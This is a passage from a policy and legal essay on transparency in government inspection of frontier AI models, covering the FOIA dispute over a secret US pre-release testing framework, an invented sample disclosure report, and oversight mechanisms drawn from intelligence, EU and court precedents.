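Full state access creates its own danger. A government with access to every leading developer's systems may gain unrestricted versions of all their models and knowledge of flaws that nobody else has found. It could use these for surveillance or for attacks on opponents. In the United States, the NSA director decides which models count as covered, and the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. Pozen warns that secrecy strengthens the executive against legislatures and courts, because the executive holds most of the secrets.

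A secret tool held by a government can leak and harm the public. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for use in its own operations and built an attack tool around it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

This is a strong argument against letting inspectors keep or use what they inspect, but a weaker one against inspection itself, because without inspection a company's managers would still hold the same abilities. A statute could assign inspection to an agency with no spying or military role, keep the weights on the developer's machines, and make it a crime to use findings for any purpose other than oversight. It could also require the agency to report software flaws to the companies that can fix them. These limits would work only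 if someone outside the executive branch could check whether officials obeyed them.

### People in countries without a developer

WannaCry disrupted appointments for patients in England, who had no vote on what the NSA kept secret. Most of the world is in a similar position with frontier AI. A hospital in Kenya may depend on an American model or be attacked by one, but Kenyans don't elect the president who sets American policy or the attorney general who can sue OpenAI in California.

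Under one principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would give a say to far too many people. American interest rates affect Kenyan borrowers, but few people think Kenyans should vote on who runs the Federal Reserve. Applied to AI, the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything the major developers do.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people abroad, even without a vote, are entitled not to face serious danger without a justification, and to receive warnings and compensation. Lazar's theory supports part of this. He thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community that authorises a power, which seems to exclude foreigners, but also to people whose freedom the system limits, many of whom live abroad. *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (Buchanan, 2002) separates legitimacy from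 political authority and treats legitimacy as more central to the morality of power. This distinction helps because Kenyans can ask whether the United States is justified in exposing them to a risk even though they owe American regulators no obedience.

A developer's home government can justify withholding attack methods from other states because it answers to its own voters and can't share secrets with everyone. Those reasons don't justify withholding a warning that a model can break into hospital systems. The EU can demand more because developers want to sell to its customers. Small countries have little to bargain with, and even Britain has found that its access depends partly on the US government.

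Joint testing could give smaller countries more influence. An international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya. It can't compel a developer to do anything, but members could agree on common tests and warn one another about dangerous results. A treaty body could go further by employing inspectors from many countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Its members would still have to persuade the United States to admit those inspectors.

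## Reporting to legislatures, courts and the public

Legislators and courts need some record of what the examiners did in order to question or review an inspection. Parts of that record may be too dangerous or too valuable to publish, but the rest can be public.

### What an overseer can publish

An overseer can normally publish six facts about an evaluation without exposing weights, trade secrets or a working attack: that it took place, what access the examiners had, an outline of the method, the verdict, any dissent, and the action that followed. The example disclosure below is invented, including the inspectorate, the developer and the model, Larkspur 4.

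| Item | What the inspectorate publishes | What it withholds, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Test | It tested Larkspur 4 from 1 to 26 February 2027, before release. It gives the hash of the tested weights. | Nothing |
| Access | Examiners used the weights on the developer's premises, a version without safeguards, and six months of logs. They had the final safeguards for two days. | The model's architecture, which is a trade secret |
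| Method | The model tried to take over a simulated hospital network with no defenders. Examiners also hid 20 flaws in test copies of the model, to check their own methods, and found 14. | The test tasks, until new ones replace them, so that developers can't train on them |
| Result | 9 successes in 40 attempts without safeguards, and none in 300 with them | The steps of the attacks, for 90 days, so that software makers can repair the flaws |
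| Verdict | Acceptable for public use with safeguards on. Not acceptable for unsupervised work on live networks. | Nothing |
| Dissent | One of five examiners wanted to delay approval because two days was too short to test the safeguards. | The examiner's name, to prevent pressure |
| Action | The developer must block unsupervised network access and allow a second test by 30 April. | The safeguards' settings while they are in use, because they would help people evade them |

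A criminal who read this would learn that Larkspur 4 is worth stealing, but not how to attack a hospital. Legislators would learn enough to ask why the examiners had only two days with the safeguards, and statisticians would trust the verdict a little less because the examiners missed 6 of the 20 planted flaws.

Publication still has drawbacks. Competitors learn roughly how capable the model is, and investors may be alarmed. Someone may be able to combine many harmless details into something harmful, which intelligence agencies call the mosaic effect. The existence of a test can also be sensitive if the developer has not announced the model. An inspectorate could delay the notice until release, but it would also need a fixed limit, perhaps six months, because some models are never released.

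An overseer that chooses which tests to report could publish only those that make it look competent. A numbered public register of reports would make this harder, because anyone could notice a gap in the numbers and ask about the missing report.

### The unpublished American framework

The United States has not published even the rules of its pre-release testing. The administration finished the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409 around 1 August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An unnamed White House official seemed to concede that the framework is unclassified, but told Axios this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

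Officials went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy. They had some reason to be, because a company outside the process can't tell whether its next model will be covered. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, agreed in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

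On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. One of the four was the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cybersecurity. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to justify anything they withheld and, where only part of a document was secret, to describe how much. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

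Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the executive branch now runs a secret regulatory regime whose rules neither the public nor Congress has seen. It contrasts this secrecy with the detailed reports that OpenAI and independent evaluators published within roughly six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The group asked for the records by 30 September because, according to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), Congress was about to decide whether to extend legal protections for companies that share cyber-threat information, and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

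The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October ONCD sent a letter for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, not even in part. Protect Democracy posted the letter with the government's index, a list that describes each record and the exemptions claimed for it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

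| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and privilege) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

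The group had also asked for the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, but the index lists no record described that way. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no later ruling is known.

### Testing the government's reasons

In such a case the judge reviews the refusal afresh, requires the agency to justify it, and reads exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated dispute. The government's reasons for refusing are much stronger for some of the three kinds of record than for others.

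The national-security exemption matters most for the framework itself. It applies only to properly classified information, and the official's remark in August suggests the framework was not classified then. But an agency may classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes responsibility for the decision. Courts also rarely overrule officials on what would harm national security, and a judge would give little weight to an anonymous comment to a reporter. The government's case depends heavily on when and why it classified the seven-page document.

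Some of the contents are already known unofficially. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would keep models in high-security environments, log everyone who used them, and involve officials from several agencies in each review. Publishing those provisions seems unlikely to cause the "grave damage" the government cited. Other provisions may be more sensitive, for example if they describe where the models are kept. That would justify redacting those passages, but the government claims it can't separate any releasable passage from the rest.

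The statute behind Exemption 3 does not fit the framework well. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, whereas the framework is a set of rules that the government wrote for companies. In a 2025 case about surveillance records, the national-security and statutory exemptions raised the same question because both concerned intelligence sources and methods, according to the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). ONCD relies on a different statute, so it needs a separate argument. The CIA had also already released a redacted version of a senators' letter involved in that case, which shows that even an intelligence agency can sometimes publish part of a document.

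Exemption 5 protects officials' discussions before a decision, so that they can give frank advice. The White House had announced that the framework was finished, and companies were about to act on it, but in August the White House defended the secrecy partly by calling the framework an evolving document. The government had also discussed the framework with outsiders with their own interests, and in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to treat papers exchanged with such outsiders as internal.

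The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover finished documents. An agency may hold papers to which the president's privilege applies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, therefore went too far when he told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the government had circulated it widely as policy. Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reported that the administration has also claimed the privilege for a memo advising the president on his acceptance of a jet from Qatar. The claim is much less convincing for the framework, because the framework tells companies what to expect.

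The government has a better argument for withholding the draft executive order, because Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and the final order is public. But this draft is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. FOIA doesn't require an agency to write a new explanation, so Protect Democracy could win on this point and still not learn why officials think they have the authority.

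The government has more reason to withhold the partner lists than any other records. It derived them from the companies' confidential customer lists, and the names would tell an attacker who holds an unreleased model. But it could still publish its selection criteria, the number of partners in each industry, and whether any foreign government is among them. The emails begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were evidently clearing partners before they had finished the rules. These clearances are also somewhat at odds with the White House's statement that it does not approve releases, although clearing a customer for early access is not quite the same as approving a release.

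Protect Democracy has a good case for the release of much of the framework, unless officials classified it properly, but a weak case for the release of the partners' names. The judge can read the 60 pages of records privately before deciding, which would take an afternoon.

### The halt in the testing centre's reports

CAISI, the American testing centre, used to publish assessments of models. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing them while the government carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had already told the centre to take down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued its evaluations in private.

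In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the centre was still not publishing its research, although the framework was complete by August and Congress had started asking about the delay that month. A pause of a few weeks would have been reasonable while agencies decided which results were too sensitive to publish. The White House answered the news agency's specific questions about the centre with a general statement about the president's AI initiatives.

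One explanation for the halt is security, because a foreign government might use an assessment to decide which American model to steal. Another is rivalry between agencies. Some officials told reporters that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Both explanations may be partly true. Security would justify withholding attack methods and some scores, but hardly justifies withholding whether a test took place.

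The Associated Press compares the centre with the American road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The comparison has limits, because AI test results could help attackers in a way that crash results can't. But crash results show the public which cars protect their passengers, and a short verdict on an AI model could likewise inform the public about its safety.

### When the overseer is also a customer

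The American government buys AI models as well as testing them. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

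After Anthropic sued, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures in March, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under a different law. Neither of these early rulings settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

The dispute seems to have affected oversight too. Hindustan Times reports that some officials linked it to the April removal of the testing centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the export directive that led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, nobody had used that legal authority to control access to an AI model before. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

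This sequence does not prove that the June directive was retaliation. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and in the same month the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, to limit a launch. An impartial regulator might have restricted both companies, but it would normally have given reasons that outsiders could compare. Without such reasons, the public can't tell whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous than OpenAI's or its relations with the government were merely worse. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that an administration with a record of retaliation has not earned blind trust. Allen writes for the organisation that is suing, but the point about trust would apply to any government.

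A government that buys AI models from the developers it oversees may punish a supplier whose restrictions are inconvenient, even where those restrictions make the model safer for everyone else. It may also go easy on a supplier it can't replace. A separate testing body with its own budget would reduce both risks, as long as the officials who negotiate contracts can't dismiss its director. If that body published the same types of information about every developer, anyone could check whether companies with similar results received similar treatment.

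### British reports and European files

UK AISI's publications show how much an overseer can safely disclose. In its report on the Zero Energy range, the institute disclosed a set-up error and a failed prediction. These disclosures let readers discount the result without showing them how to break into a network. The institute has also reported on some of the strongest models in cyber operations, so the American government can hardly argue that publishing any account of such tests is too dangerous.

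However, the institute reports by choice, and no statute requires it to publish dissenting views or list the tests it has kept private. It also depends on developers for access, which they could refuse after an unwelcome report. People can request its records under Britain's freedom-of-information law, which has exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

The European Union's formal rules mainly protect the company under investigation. The European Commission's implementing regulation gives the developer a right to see the file before any fine, but gives the public no equivalent right. The developer's outside lawyers and experts may use what they read only in those proceedings and related cases, and they have no right to see confidential or internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel.

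Two provisions could indirectly help the public. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version of the document with a short public description of each omission. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These provisions make it harder for a developer to claim that everything is secret, but they apply only to documents the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, and an evaluation may end without such proceedings. The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to publish the result of an evaluation.

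Anyone can request EU documents under a 2001 access law, but the law has exceptions for commercial interests and inspections, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. EU courts have also often let the Commission presume that an investigation file is confidential. The public will therefore probably learn more from a voluntary British report than from a compulsory EU evaluation, unless the Commission publishes a summary.

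### Who can examine secret oversight?

Some evidence will stay secret under any system, so someone outside the inspectorate has to read it on the public's behalf. Democracies have done this most with intelligence agencies. In the 1970s, after a Senate inquiry exposed illegal spying on Americans, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and a special court for surveillance warrants, which have had an uneven record since.

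Cleared legislators often can't act on the secrets they learn. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but felt unable to reveal why, and the public found out from Edward Snowden three months later. A committee that oversees AI inspections therefore needs a practical way to publish over the executive's objection, such as voting to publish and then giving the government a short time to ask a court to intervene.

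Legislators also need their own staff and their own copies of the evidence. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly searched computers used by the Senate committee investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners. The committee still published a summary of about 500 pages from its report of more than 6,000. Congress could start investigating AI systems without waiting for the lawsuit, because FOIA's exemptions don't entitle agencies to withhold records from Congress.

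Inspectors general are investigators inside a government department who report to both its head and the legislature. They can read the files behind a decision, so they are good at finding errors that others miss. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former campaign adviser to Trump. The surveillance court had approved all four applications. An AI inspector general could similarly compare a published verdict with the transcripts. But the office's independence depends on its protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

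Closed court sessions have a different weakness, because judges usually hear only from the government. In 2011 Judge John Bates of the surveillance court complained that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme for the third time in less than three years. He learned of the error only when officials admitted it. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside advocates in cases that raise new legal questions. In a closed hearing on an AI model, such an advocate would also need a technical adviser to interpret the evidence, since neither the advocate nor the government's lawyer could do so.

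Independent panels can bring in that expertise. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board contradicted official claims about the NSA's collection of telephone records in 2014, but in January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, which left it without a quorum. A panel can also be as closed as the agency that created it. In November 2026 a federal judge called Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology led by Elon Musk and others, "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The groups that sued argue that federal law requires such panels to hold public meetings and have a balanced membership. The judge has not yet decided whether this panel broke the law.

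Delayed release works without any of these bodies, but American intelligence secrets often stay classified for 25 years. For AI, it is better to tie release to events than to dates. An inspectorate could publish the steps of an attack once companies have fixed the flaws, and its test tasks once it has replaced them.

For AI inspection, a legislature would do best to have both an inspector general who reads every file and a committee that can publish. The inspector general would find the errors, and the committee would be harder for a president or minister to dismiss. Neither would be enough alone, and both would need to hire people who can tell a strong evaluation from a weak one.

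### Two court cases on secret algorithms

Courts have already had to decide how much a person may learn about a secret system that affects them. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after considering a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, but he could not check how it had reached that rating because its maker, Northpointe, treated the weighting of its inputs as a trade secret.

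The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about himself that the program used, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score could not be the deciding factor, and that judges must receive written warnings about the program's secrecy and limits. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The warnings the court required in Loomis resemble the limits that a good evaluation report would state. The court's argument that Loomis could check the inputs is less convincing, because a correct answer can still be given an absurd weight. A developer would have the same difficulty if an AI regulator showed it the test questions and the final grade but not the scoring method.

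*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) had a different outcome. The school district rated teachers with a secret statistical program from the software company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but they could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's score could also change everyone else's.

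A federal judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but allowed a trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure before taking away their jobs. He explained that SAS could keep its trade secrets because the proper remedy would be to stop the district from using the scores this way. The case settled before trial that October, with the district agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

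The Houston case offers a way to protect a company's secrets without shifting the burden to someone else. If a government can't explain an AI system's output, it can decline to use that output against people, and the developer doesn't have to publish anything. The same limit could apply to an overseer's own methods. If officials barred a model from the market because of a secret test, a court could require them to let the developer verify the result or stop relying on it.

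Neither case would help Protect Democracy much. Loomis faced prison and the teachers faced dismissal, so they could claim a right to a fair procedure. A citizen who only wants to know whether the government tests AI models properly has no comparable claim and must rely on disclosure laws and elected representatives. Both cases also concerned scoring formulas that an expert with full access could have explained. With a large neural network, even complete disclosure might not explain the result to the person affected.
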